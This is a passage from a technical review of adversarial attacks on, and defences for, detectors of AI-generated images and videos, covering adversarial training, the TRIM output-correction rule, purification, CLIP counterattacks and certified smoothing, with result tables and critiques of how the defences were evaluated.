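| TRADES | 0.916 | 71.5% | 63.4% | 54.0% | 28.4% |
| MART | 0.905 | 68.5% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| Tau-Anchor | 0.941 | 77.9% | 69.2% | 59.3% | 21.1% |

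None of the four adversarially trained versions collapsed, not even the two whose losses had failed for Zhang and colleagues. The choice of loss made fairly little difference. Tau-Anchor's extra term mainly protects the most vulnerable fakes. Without it, the attack budget needed to break the weakest tenth fell from 3.0/255 to 1.9/255, while the median budget hardly changed.

The attacks also look credible. Cakiroglu and colleagues used 100-step PGD, and their checks with APGD and Square, a query-based attack, found few additional failures. On AIGVDBench, Tau-Anchor caught 88.3% of fakes at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 47.3% at 8/255. With PGD, 97% of the attacked fakes evaded it at 16/255, and all of them did at 32/255. Because the robustness fades as the limit rises, it is unlikely to come from broken gradients.

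The robustness seems to come mostly from the encoder. On AIGVDBench, training with labels raised the median margin from 0.022 to 0.268, but it also raised the reach at 1/255 from 0.0022 to 0.0234, so the typical break budget stayed at about 10/255. The training did improve accuracy, which was very poor on political video with the linear layer on Δ-CLIP. This may explain why starting from a robust encoder helps. If the reach is smaller than the margin from the beginning, the detector can lower its PGD-AT loss by learning from the image instead of ignoring it.

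Cakiroglu and colleagues report no comparable run from ordinary CLIP, so their experiment doesn't prove that the starting point is decisive. They also differ from Zhang and colleagues in using a smaller training budget, a one-step attack, a mostly frozen encoder and video instead of single images. Training ordinary CLIP and a robust encoder with the same recipe, on real and generated photographs, would separate these explanations.

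It is also hard to say how much clean accuracy the detector loses by becoming robust. On AIGVDBench, Tau-Anchor has an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.956 for a linear layer on ordinary CLIP, but Tau-Anchor's encoder is larger and was partly retrained for the task. On a collection that includes videos from recent commercial generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, which neither detector saw in training, ordinary CLIP does better, with an AUROC of 0.856 compared with 0.802 for Tau-Anchor. When the two were trained on a different video benchmark, the ordinary detector caught 42.0% of these fakes and Tau-Anchor caught 38.0%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Under an attack at 2/255, the ordinary detector caught none and Tau-Anchor caught 30.4%.

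## Adversarial training for semantic edits and for generated faces

Adversarial training that starts from an ordinary network has mostly collapsed on images of arbitrary content. Two studies that worked mainly with faces report much better results. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, retrained three detectors to catch generated faces whose content an attacker had subtly altered. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* describes detectors trained on faces with perturbed pixels. Both sets of detectors became much harder to fool, but the gains may not extend far beyond the attacks and faces used in training.

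### Retraining on edited faces

The attack by Abdullah and colleagues makes a visible change to a generated face, such as adding a smile, glasses or lipstick, without adding noise. The attacker chooses the change, has an image generator redraw the face with it, and adjusts the generator until a substitute detector classifies the result as real. The attacker never sees or queries the target detector.

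Abdullah and colleagues first trained eight detectors on 16,000 faces, half of them photographs and half images from StyleGAN2, the GAN that the attacker also uses. They then edited 1,000 test fakes and compared the recall, the share of fakes each detector caught:

ΔR = (R₁ − R₂) / R₁

where R₁ is the recall on ordinary fakes and R₂ the recall on edited ones. ΔR is therefore a relative loss, not a difference in percentage points. UnivFD, which they call UnivCLIP, caught 92.2% of ordinary fakes. Its largest loss, 12.47%, left it catching about 81% of the edited ones. Gram-Net, a convolutional network that examines texture, dropped from 99.6% to about 53%.

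The three detectors that had held up best were trained further on 5,000 images, a balanced mix of photographs and edited fakes, with another 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The attacker adapted by retraining the substitute detector on the same edited fakes and using it to make 1,000 new ones.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary fakes, before retraining | ΔR before retraining | ΔR after retraining |
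|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 99.6% | 47.20% | 3.43% |
| Patch-Forensics | 91.3% | 40.96% | 15.57% |
| UnivFD | 92.2% | 12.47% | 1.12% |

The loss of accuracy on clean images is only partly known. On the 2,000 test images, the retrained classifiers had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, between 94.58% and 99.40%. With equal numbers of photographs and fakes, the classifier with the lowest score could have flagged at most about 11% of the photographs. But the fakes in that test were edited, and Abdullah and colleagues don't report how many ordinary fakes the retrained classifiers caught.

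The two ΔR columns also come from different attacks, the original one before retraining and the adapted one after it, so part of the improvement could mean that the adapted attack was weaker. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, where they tested D³, a CLIP-based detector trained on neither attack. D³ was 80.8% accurate on the ordinary faces, 78.8% on the images from the original attack and 75.2% on those from the adapted attack. So the adapted attack was, if anything, slightly stronger, at least against D³.

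The Patch-Forensics result is less certain. When Shahjahan and colleagues repeated the original attack on that detector, they measured a loss of 72.76% instead of 40.96%, and correspondence with Abdullah and colleagues did not resolve the difference. Shahjahan and colleagues did not repeat the tests of Gram-Net or UnivFD.

Abdullah and colleagues recommend adversarial training as a temporary measure but warn against concluding that it is "a robust measure against such attacks". The detectors still lost some recall, and an attacker could adapt in other ways that change the edited images more. Shahjahan and colleagues go further and argue that an attacker who retrains the substitute can still significantly degrade the defence. Abdullah and colleagues had expected this too, but it didn't happen for Gram-Net and UnivFD in their experiment. They tried only one round of adaptation by one method,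 though, which is a mild test. Carlini and Farid had earlier used the target detector's gradients to manipulate a StyleGAN generator, but nobody seems to have tried that on the retrained detectors.

A better encoder helped even more than adversarial training. Abdullah and colleagues put a linear layer on an OpenCLIP encoder pretrained on two billion captioned images, and this detector lost at most 0.41% of its recall even though it was not trained on any edited fakes. They could not give the attacker the same encoder because the software was incompatible, and they suspect that the advantage may go to whichever side has the stronger encoder.

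### Training on perturbed faces

*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* deals with the more familiar threat of small pixel changes. Its detectors are a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet. Neither uses CLIP. Unlike PGD-AT, their training uses the original images alongside the perturbed ones:

loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), y), with λ = 1

The first term trains the detector to stay accurate on clean images. The paper doesn't report the perturbation budget ε, which is a serious omission. The undefended detectors scored 0% under attack, but similar detectors fail at budgets below 1/255, so we can't infer the attack's strength from that score.

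The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy, in percent, when its training data included all five collections of faces.

| Test images | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (real) | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.02 |
| LFW (real) | 99.97 | 99.92 | 89.02 |
| Selfie (real) | 99.99 | 99.72 | 97.18 |
| SFHQ (generated) | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |
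| SDFace (generated) | 99.98 | 82.53 | 70.77 |

These results are unusually strong for a detector under white-box attack. The drop in clean accuracy is almost entirely on SDFace, where the detector now misses about one fake in six. The vision transformer did slightly better, with 75.78% on attacked SDFace images and at least 97% on each of the other collections.

The results change when the training data include only one real and one generated collection. The next table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy on the collections it was not trained on.

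| Training data | Test images | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW and SFHQ | CelebA (real) | 94.35 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| LFW and SFHQ | Selfie (real) | 41.36 | 11.05 | 6.37 |
| LFW and SFHQ | SDFace (generated) | 86.89 | 99.39 | 64.50 |
| CelebA and SDFace | LFW (real) | 100.00 | 95.96 | 21.23 |
| CelebA and SDFace | Selfie (real) | 28.77 | 92.03 | 48.13 |
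| CelebA and SDFace | SFHQ (generated) | 100.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

The paper cites the rise in accuracy on attacked SDFace images, from 0% to 64.50%, as evidence that adversarial training helps on unfamiliar data. But the same detector classifies more than 98% of unattacked CelebA photographs as fake. On a test set split evenly between CelebA and SDFace, its clean accuracy would be 50.5%, about the same as guessing, compared with 90.6% after ordinary training. The detector trained on the other pair makes the opposite error, classifying nearly all SFHQ fakes as real.

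One possible reason is that the detector learned to tell the collections apart. Differences in framing, sharpness or background would be larger than faint generator traces and harder to remove with small perturbations. They would also be useless or misleading on a new collection. The paper reports only accuracy, which depends on the threshold, so a badly placed threshold could also be part of the problem.

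The paper's preferred detector classifies DIRE's reconstruction differences instead of the images. After adversarial training on all five collections, its accuracy under attack was above 99.8% on each. However, the published algorithm computes the attack's gradient before the reconstruction step, so the attack probably doesn't target the complete detector. Some results support this. With LFW and SFHQ as training data, accuracy on Selfie photographs rose from 25.60% without an attack to 40.47% with one, which a working attack can't produce. When Jiang and colleagues attacked the whole DIRE pipeline, adversarial training gave almost no protection.

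### Narrow images and familiar attacks

The strongest evidence that faces are an easier domain comes from a control in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*. The same adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on photographs and fakes of ImageNet subjects lowered clean accuracy from 99.28% to 67.62%. Accuracy under attack was also exactly 67.62%, because the detector gave every image the same answer. This is the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found, apparently reproduced by a separate group. (A second non-face result in the paper is identical to the LFW row above in all four values, so it is probably a copying error.)

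The paper's explanation is that faces follow fairly fixed patterns, so a generator's mistakes stand out, while ImageNet images vary in subject, pose, lighting and background. That seems plausible, but differences between the face collections could have produced the same contrast.

Low resolution may also help. Zou (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a ResNet-18 on 32 × 32 pixel images of ten classes of everyday subjects, with fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Under a 500-step white-box attack at a budget of 0.033, slightly more than 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy from 4.1% to 58.5%. Clean accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 82.9%. These images contain about one forty-ninth as many pixel values as CLIP's usual input, so an attacker can combine fewer small changes. They can also hold few fine generator traces, so a detector might rely on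 coarser, more stable differences. The drawback is that the detector was not very accurate even before adversarial training.

The size of the attack space is harder to compare. *D4* (2022), a paper on combining detectors, cites a bound for pixel attacks. Let g be the gradient of the score and γ the change in score that the attacker needs. In the linear approximation, the number k of mutually perpendicular perturbations that each achieve this change within an L2 budget ε satisfies

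k ≤ ε²‖g‖² / γ²

For the earlier fake, with a score of 3 and gradients of about 0.01, the L2 budget that matches a change of 1/255 in every pixel value allows 3 such directions, and the budget for 8/255 allows 247. An adversarially trained detector has to resist all of these directions and every combination of them.

An attacker who edits faces has fewer options than one who uses PGD. Abdullah and colleagues used eight text prompts, and every result had to be a convincing face that StyleGAN2 could generate. The attack also altered skin tone and texture, so more than eight edits were possible, but these constraints still exclude nearly all of the pixel patterns available to PGD.

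In that study the attacker also edited only fakes, so any trace of editing was evidence that an image was fake, and a retrained detector could learn to look for it. Attacks on both classes can also reveal the label if the detector has seen the same kind of perturbation in training, because the noise added to a fake pushes the detector's output towards "real" and the noise added to a photograph pushes it towards "fake".

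This may explain some of Serrano and colleagues' results for manipulated faces at 9/255. They tested detectors on images perturbed to fool undefended copies of the same models. Training on three attacks reduced the share of these images that fooled the detectors from 85.7% to 1.1%, while average clean AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.951. On faces from another dataset, however, the attacks' success rate rose after training, from 53% to 59.1%. Detectors trained only on single-step FGSM seem to have learned what that particular attack looks like, since they resisted it almost perfectly but PGD still fooled four of the five more than half the time.

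Adversarial training on one kind of change can give little protection against another. Zou's training against pixel noise gave no protection against small rotations and shifts, and training on rotations and shifts gave almost none against noise. In *Realism to Deception* (2025), retraining a face detector on images smoothed with one filter raised its AUROC on such images from 0.58 to 0.90, but only from 0.21 to 0.24 on faces processed with a stronger combination of tools. Training on the stronger combination worked better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on that combination and about 0.7 on two milder treatments. However, *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (2024) reports that adversarial training on one collection of face videos improved AUROC under PGD on two others.

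Training on known attacks can also work for general images. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a mixture-of-experts defence with separate modules for different attack types and a shared module for what the attacks have in common. They report that it improves accuracy under attack over existing defences by an average of 18.92% on ProGAN images and 12.56% on Stable Diffusion images, without losing accuracy on clean images.

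Whether the encoder needs training seems to depend on how far the attack moves its embeddings. If Abdullah and colleagues kept UnivFD's encoder frozen, retraining the linear layer alone stopped nearly all the edited faces. But ordinary CLIP already resisted most of them, so retraining had little to fix. PGD moves ordinary CLIP's embeddings so far that a linear layer has almost no stable features to use. The face detectors in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* started from 0% under attack, and their training apparently updated the whole network, which allowed the features to change. A direct test for CLIP-based detectors would be to run PGD-AT on generated faces twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and attack both versions at a stated budget.

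## Correcting the detector's output at test time

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues kept ordinary detectors and corrected their outputs afterwards. Their method, TRIM (Training-free Robust Detection via Information-theoretic Measures), reverses the detector's classification when its outputs suggest an attack, since there are only two possible answers. With TRIM, UnivFD correctly classified every PGD image on two datasets, all of which it had misclassified without the defense. This result is weak evidence of security, because the attack did not account for TRIM and the tests with adapted attacks were mild.

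### How TRIM decides to reverse a verdict

TRIM first computes the entropy of the detector's output,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the image is fake. Entropy is close to 0 when the detector is almost certain, and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, at p = 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that successful white-box attacks tend to produce very low entropy, because they keep pushing the score long after the verdict has changed. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports the same for ordinary image classifiers, with entropy falling further as the attack gets stronger. Black-box attacks often leave the entropy high, since without gradients they tend to end up near the decision boundary. TRIM therefore reverses any verdict whose entropy lies below a lower limit or above an upper one.

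If the entropy is within the limits, TRIM makes an altered copy of the image. For UnivFD, it blurs the image slightly, takes a random crop covering 50–100% of the area, enlarges the crop and mirrors it. The detector then scores the copy, and TRIM reverses the original classification if the KL divergence between the outputs for the original and the copy exceeds 1.

The entropy limits for UnivFD are 10⁻⁶ and 0.6. With natural logarithms, these correspond to scores of about ±16.7 and ±0.9, which gives the following rule.

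| UnivFD's score s | UnivFD's verdict | TRIM's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| below −16.7 | real | fake |
| −16.7 to −0.9 | real | real, unless the blurred copy disagrees |
| −0.9 to 0 | real | fake |
| 0 to 0.9 | fake | real |
| 0.9 to 16.7 | fake | fake, unless the blurred copy disagrees |
| above 16.7 | fake | real |

The earlier fake with a score of 3 has an entropy of 0.19, so TRIM goes on to the blurred copy. If the copy scores 2.5, the divergence is only 0.007 and the verdict stays "fake".

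A perturbation of 1/255 lowered this image's score by 5.9, so in the same linear approximation one of 8/255 lowers it by about 47, to −44. The entropy is then around 10⁻¹⁸, far below the limit, and TRIM changes "real" back to "fake". The weaker attack at 1/255 leaves the score at −2.9 and the entropy at an unremarkable 0.20, so the verdict depends on the copy. If blurring and cropping undo enough of the perturbation to raise the copy's score to 2, the divergence is 1.8 and TRIM corrects the verdict, but if they raise it only to 0, the divergence is 0.49 and the fake passes as real.

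When the original verdict is confident, the divergence is roughly −ln q, where q is the probability that the detector gives to that same verdict on the copy. The divergence exceeds TRIM's threshold of 1 when q is below about 37%, so TRIM reverses a confident verdict only if the detector classifies the copy the other way with at least 63% confidence. Zhang and colleagues first tried using the copy's verdict alone, and added the divergence because some attacked images were still misclassified. But with this threshold, the divergence can hardly ever correct the result when the copy's verdict is wrong. It probably helps mainly on clean images, where it keeps the original verdict if blurring has only narrowly changed the copy's verdict.

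The divergence also doesn't distinguish a shift toward "real" from a shift toward "fake". If UnivFD rates a photograph as 72% likely to be real and its copy as 99.8% likely, the correction would label the photograph fake, even though UnivFD rated both as probably real. This is presumably rare.

### Results for UnivFD

Zhang and colleagues compared TRIM with three older test-time defences, all developed for ordinary image classifiers. Feature squeezing compares the model's output on an image with its output on simplified versions of it, such as one with fewer colours. DiffPure and TPAP try to clean the image before classification. The figures below are UnivFD's accuracies in percent, with PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255.

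| Defence | ProGAN, no attack | ProGAN, PGD | ProGAN, AutoAttack | GenImage, no attack | GenImage, PGD | GenImage, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Feature squeezing | 98.58 | 32.68 | 0.04 | 90.79 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| DiffPure | 62.50 | 60.71 | 60.30 | 60.71 | 59.63 | 56.20 |
| TPAP | 71.30 | 98.74 | 56.32 | 51.94 | 47.73 | 47.70 |
| TRIM | 98.18 | 100.00 | 87.62 | 85.19 | 100.00 | 71.97 |

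TRIM lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on ProGAN and 6.6 on GenImage. Part of the loss probably comes from the upper entropy limit, which reverses every verdict between 50% and 71% confidence. If UnivFD is right on 60% of such images, TRIM is right on only 40%. UnivFD is less accurate on GenImage even without TRIM, so more of its scores there are likely to be close to the decision boundary.

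TRIM is more accurate under PGD than on clean images, by almost 15 points on GenImage. As with the results of Singhi and colleagues, this can't happen if the attack targets the system under test. The attacked images were made to fool UnivFD without TRIM, and TRIM was then tested on them.

### Where the correct answers come from

Zhang and colleagues also trained UnivFD on ProGAN images and tested it on other generators, keeping the same TRIM thresholds. Accuracies are in percent.

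| Test images | TRIM, no attack | TRIM, PGD | TRIM, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 98.18 | 100.00 | 96.62 |
| GenImage | 66.40 | 99.40 | 68.85 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.66 | 99.65 | 56.55 |

The detector is barely better than chance on clean Stable Diffusion images but almost perfect on attacked ones. The attack can't have taught the detector to recognise Stable Diffusion images, so the information must come from somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues instead present the result as robustness that generalises surprisingly well.

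The information TRIM uses to correct the output comes from the attacker, because PGD uses the true label to decide which way to push the score. Suppose UnivFD wrongly gives a Stable Diffusion fake a score of −1. PGD is given the label "fake", so it pushes the score further down, to about −48. TRIM treats such an extreme score as suspicious and reverses the output to "fake". The answer is correct even though UnivFD's original score gave no evidence for it. If someone ran the same attack with all the labels swapped, TRIM would get nearly every image wrong.

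The APGD column supports this explanation. Widely used implementations of APGD skip images that the model already misclassifies. If Zhang and colleagues used one of these, those images stayed unperturbed and TRIM had no direction to reverse. Accuracy under attack should then be close to clean accuracy, and it is within about 2.5 points on all three test sets.

TPAP shows a similar pattern on ProGAN, with 98.74% accuracy under PGD but only 71.30% on clean images. For any defence that uses traces of the attack, accuracy under attack partly measures how clearly the attack reveals the label.

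TRIM is still useful against attackers who are unaware of it. A standard attack on a fake will push its score far towards "real", and TRIM will catch it. But a platform would be safer treating an extreme score as a reason for human review than as proof of the opposite verdict.

### An attacker who knows the rule

Much of the current standard for testing such defences comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The paper examined nine published defences and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients were hard to use. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. For defences that transform the image at random, the paper recommends that attackers average the gradient over many random transformations. If a defence includes a step without a useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation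 of that step.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most of these already came with adaptive tests, but the tests often reused a standard attack with small changes when they should have been designed around how each defence makes its decision.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined defences that run an optimisation for each test image. None improved significantly on a fixed robust model, and some weakened the underlying model while adding computation. TRIM runs no such optimisation, but TPAP uses gradients to alter each test image.

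Zhang and colleagues tried two attacks that they call adaptive: PGD with a budget of only 1/255, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) with its margin κ set to 0, so that it can stop as soon as the wrong class is ahead. Both are meant to avoid extreme scores and so pass the entropy test. These are the accuracies for UnivFD, in percent.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Entropy test alone | Full TRIM |
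|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | PGD at 1/255 | 0.39 | 17.17 | 91.18 |
| ProGAN | C&W, κ = 0 | 31.31 | 33.46 | 83.75 |
| GenImage | PGD at 1/255 | 0.93 | 17.93 | 57.80 |
| GenImage | C&W, κ = 0 | 7.76 | 10.02 | 57.75 |

TRIM averages 87.47% on ProGAN and 57.78% on GenImage, the latter already close to guessing. The entropy test contributes little here, so the defence depends almost entirely on the blurred copy, which neither attack takes into account. An attack based on the advice of Athalye and colleagues would average its gradient over many random blurs, crops and flips to find a perturbation that still works after most of them.

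Both attacks are also designed to push a fake past the wrong boundary: UnivFD's is at 0, but TRIM's are elsewhere. A fake with a score of 3 only has to drop below 0.9 for TRIM to call it real, and in that range TRIM doesn't check a copy. In terms of score, the fake is therefore closer to a wrong verdict with TRIM than without it. A C&W attack that stops just past 0 would land in the range where TRIM restores the correct answer. Most of the attacked images must have overshot that range, or the entropy test alone would have caught them. The rule also turns a correct verdict into an error when confidence is extreme, so an attacker could in principle exploit either end of the scale. Zhang and colleagues tested neither possibility.

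Even without a better attack, TRIM's reported results imply lower accuracy than its main results show. Any image an attacker may produce at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so TRIM's true accuracy on GenImage at 8/255 is at most 57.80%, not the 100% measured under PGD. On ProGAN, the AutoAttack result limits it to 87.62%. An attack on the complete rule could push both figures much lower, though nobody appears to have published one.

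### Comparing an image with a filtered copy

TRIM's second test is closely related to feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018). Both assume that a small change to the image will disrupt an attack more than the image's own content. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, feature squeezing gave the convolutional detector CNNSpot 97.95% accuracy under PGD on ProGAN, but gave UnivFD only 32.68%, and it failed on both detectors under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues dismiss feature squeezing as unreliable because it can't withstand adaptive attacks. That objection is fair, and it is still an open question whether TRIM's blurred copy can withstand them.

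Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, studied the idea in more detail on six detectors that all use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. They applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and measured how far the score moved. They tested only whether this shift could separate attacked images from clean ones, and did not reverse any verdicts.

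In a pilot test of a linear layer on frozen CLIP, the same design as UnivFD, the score moved by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. This supports TRIM's premise that ordinary attacks overshoot by a wide margin. The shift almost disappeared when the scores were converted to probabilities, because probabilities at these scores are so close to 0 or 1 that rounding and clipping hide the difference.

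The results were more modest in the larger test. The table shows how well the linear layer and EFFORT, a detector whose training modifies selected components of CLIP's weights, distinguished attacked images from clean ones, measured by AUROC.

| Attacked images | Linear layer | EFFORT | Linear layer, after JPEG | EFFORT, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own generated faces | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
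| Other AI-generated images | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Face reenactment | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The JPEG columns are for quality 80. At quality 70 and below, no combination of filters gave a usable signal, which is a serious problem for a platform that receives compressed images. The median filter still detected the attacks in the first row, even though they included simulated JPEG compression and random resizing. But those attacks did not include the median filter, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed against EFFORT might evade both the detector and the check.

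Compression can also be mistaken for an attack. Before they settled on the median filter, Kim and colleagues cropped each image in several ways and trained a classifier on how the outputs of eight detectors changed. It reached an AUROC of 0.981 in a controlled test. On the competition's 24,404 test images, it raised false alarms on 87.2% of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, compared with 6.7% of those at 90 or above. Another method, based on unusual internal features, perfectly separated attacked from clean images in a pilot with 100 of each, but detected none of the attacked images in the full test. Zhang and colleagues report that TRIM still helps on compressed and blurred images, but this test used CNNSpot and attacked images. For a platform, it would matter more how many clean, compressed photographs TRIM wrongly reverses the detector's verdict on.

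Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-Det*, found that even without an attack, small changes shift the CLIP and DINO embeddings of generated images much further than those of photographs, and they built a detector on this difference. TRIM might therefore mistake an unattacked fake for an attacked one and call it real. Its high clean accuracy on ProGAN suggests that this is rare there, but it could be more common with other generators.

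### Why purification removes the evidence

Purification aims to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The added noise should mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model should restore a natural-looking image.

This seems to work as intended for UnivFD on ProGAN. Accuracy is 62.50% on clean images and 60.30% under AutoAttack, so the attack has almost no effect. But even on clean images, the detector has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

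An object classifier can tolerate the loss of fine detail, because a dog is still recognisable after a diffusion model has redrawn its fur, but a synthetic image detector relies on that detail. After purification, both the photograph and the fake contain pixels that a generative model produced, so the photograph may now carry the traces that the detector looks for. Cozzolino and colleagues showed this effect with regenerated photographs. The noise added during purification can also erase the original generator's traces from the fake, making the two classes even more alike.

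Choosing the right amount of noise can't fully solve the problem. How well Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ hides a difference δ between two images depends only on ‖δ‖/σ, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of δ, so the noise hides an attacker's perturbation and a generator's trace of the same norm equally well. The diffusion model applied afterwards could treat them differently, but it is trained to produce plausible images, not to preserve evidence of their origin.

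Jiang and colleagues tested purification on detectors that rely on reconstruction errors. Purifying unattacked images reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, which measures how much an image changes when a diffusion model's autoencoder compresses and restores it. They purified each fake with the generator that made it, to avoid adding another model's traces. On attacked images, accuracy after purification mostly stayed near 50%.

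They give two reasons for this. Purification erases the reconstruction error, and it doesn't remove the attack, which they had optimised through a similar diffusion process. The first reason is enough on its own, since the detectors fail even on unattacked images that have been purified. It is hard to tell from these results whether the perturbation also survives.

TPAP, a 2024 method by Tang and Zhang, applies an FGSM step to the test image to undo the attack. It relies on a classifier that has overfitted to FGSM attacks and uses no generative model. On GenImage, UnivFD's accuracy on clean images was 51.94% with TPAP.

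*TARO* (2026), a newer purifier, treats the steps of a diffusion model as denoising experts for different levels of detail and optimises the image against them. It reports better accuracy than earlier purifiers under adaptive attacks, with high clean accuracy. But these gains are for classifiers, and the method still aims to move the input towards the natural images that the diffusion model has learned. If it did this to a detector's input, it would make a fake look more like a photograph.

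### Counterattacks on CLIP's embedding

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, use CLIP itself to undo the attack. They noticed that attacked images are "falsely stable", which means that a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. Their defence adds noise n and computes

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

If τ is at least 0.2, the image counts as clean and the noise is the only change made to it. Otherwise, a few PGD steps push the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, within a budget of 4/255. The defence has no access to the correct class, so it relies on the assumption that moving an attacked image's embedding away from where it started makes correct classification more likely.

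This seems to contradict TRIM and the median filter, which treat large shifts as a sign of attack. The results probably differ because the tests apply different changes to the image. Random noise has almost no component along the attacker's chosen direction, while blurring removes fine pixel patterns, including much of the perturbation. Xing and colleagues also found that attacked images lose their stability when the noise gets stronger.

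Across 16 datasets, the counterattack raised CLIP's average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, with more steps, accuracy rose from 0.09% to 20.63%, while clean accuracy fell to 55.99%. The counterattack also raised accuracy at 1/255 from 20.00% to 33.85% for an encoder that Xing and colleagues had fine-tuned with FARE.

In these tests the attacker had CLIP's weights but did not know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include it in the optimisation but report no results for that case, so the figures are upper limits.

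None of the 16 datasets involves generated images, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a synthetic image detector. The closest case is a medical dataset with two classes, tissue with and without tumour. CLIP scored 52.02% on it without an attack, 0.08% under attack and 52.85% with the counterattack. Because CLIP was close to guessing even without an attack, this result doesn't show whether the defence would restore a faint but useful signal. That seems doubtful, because a detector's real and fake images lie close together in CLIP's embedding space, and a push in an arbitrary direction could easily move an image to the wrong side of the decision boundary. The counterattack budget of 4/255 is also large compared with the changes that flip UnivFD's classifications.

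### Defences with a guarantee

All of these methods can fail against an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Certified defences avoid this by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the verdict. The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Carlini and Farid had suggested for detectors. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the tight form of its guarantee. The smoothed detector classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common verdict. If that verdict has probability p_A under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

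R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee holds for any detector, including UnivFD, and for attackers who know everything about it.

The difficulty is that R is small. With σ = 0.25, which is about 64 brightness steps and makes an image look very grainy, R is 0.58 if 99% of the noisy copies get the same verdict. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by just 1/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.5, and changing every value by 8/255 gives 12.2. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, which supports a p_A of about 0.9999 at the usual confidence level, covering a norm of 12.2 would require σ to be about 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and no detector could classify an image through that much noise.

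Smaller guarantees are possible but require a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certifying one input usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies. The detector also has to recognise fakes in noisy images, which UnivFD's training does not prepare it for.

Close pairs of images limit certification just as they limit robust encoders. The certified radii of a photograph and a fake can't add up to more than the distance between them, so if a photograph and its regenerated copy are close together, at least one of them can have only a small certified radius.

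Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the encoder's embedding instead of a verdict. They average the embeddings of many noisy copies and prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the attacked image's smoothed embedding and the clean image's original one:

similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

S measures how well the embedding withstands noise, where 1 means no change, and ε is the attack's L2 budget. Xia and colleagues apply this to CLIP and other encoders. They add a trained denoiser and a small correction network to raise S without changing the encoder's weights.

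Certifying the embedding may not protect UnivFD, because a small movement of the embedding could change its verdict. Xia and colleagues define a certified radius using a similarity of 0.5, which allows an angle of 60 degrees. That may be enough to keep an image of a dog from being classified as a car. But if an embedding of length 1 lies 0.02 from the boundary between real and fake, ruling out a change of verdict would take a similarity of about 0.9998. Even with ε = 0, the formula gives that similarity only if the noise itself hardly moves the embedding. The added denoiser could also remove generator traces, as a purifier does.

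No published study appears to have tested a certified defence on a detector of this kind. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) certifies detection only for AI-generated images in which the generator's developer has hidden a watermark. It proves that no perturbation below a given L2 norm can remove or forge the watermark. Smoothing suits watermarks better because their designer can make them strong enough to survive the noise, whereas a passive detector has to rely on whatever traces the generator leaves.

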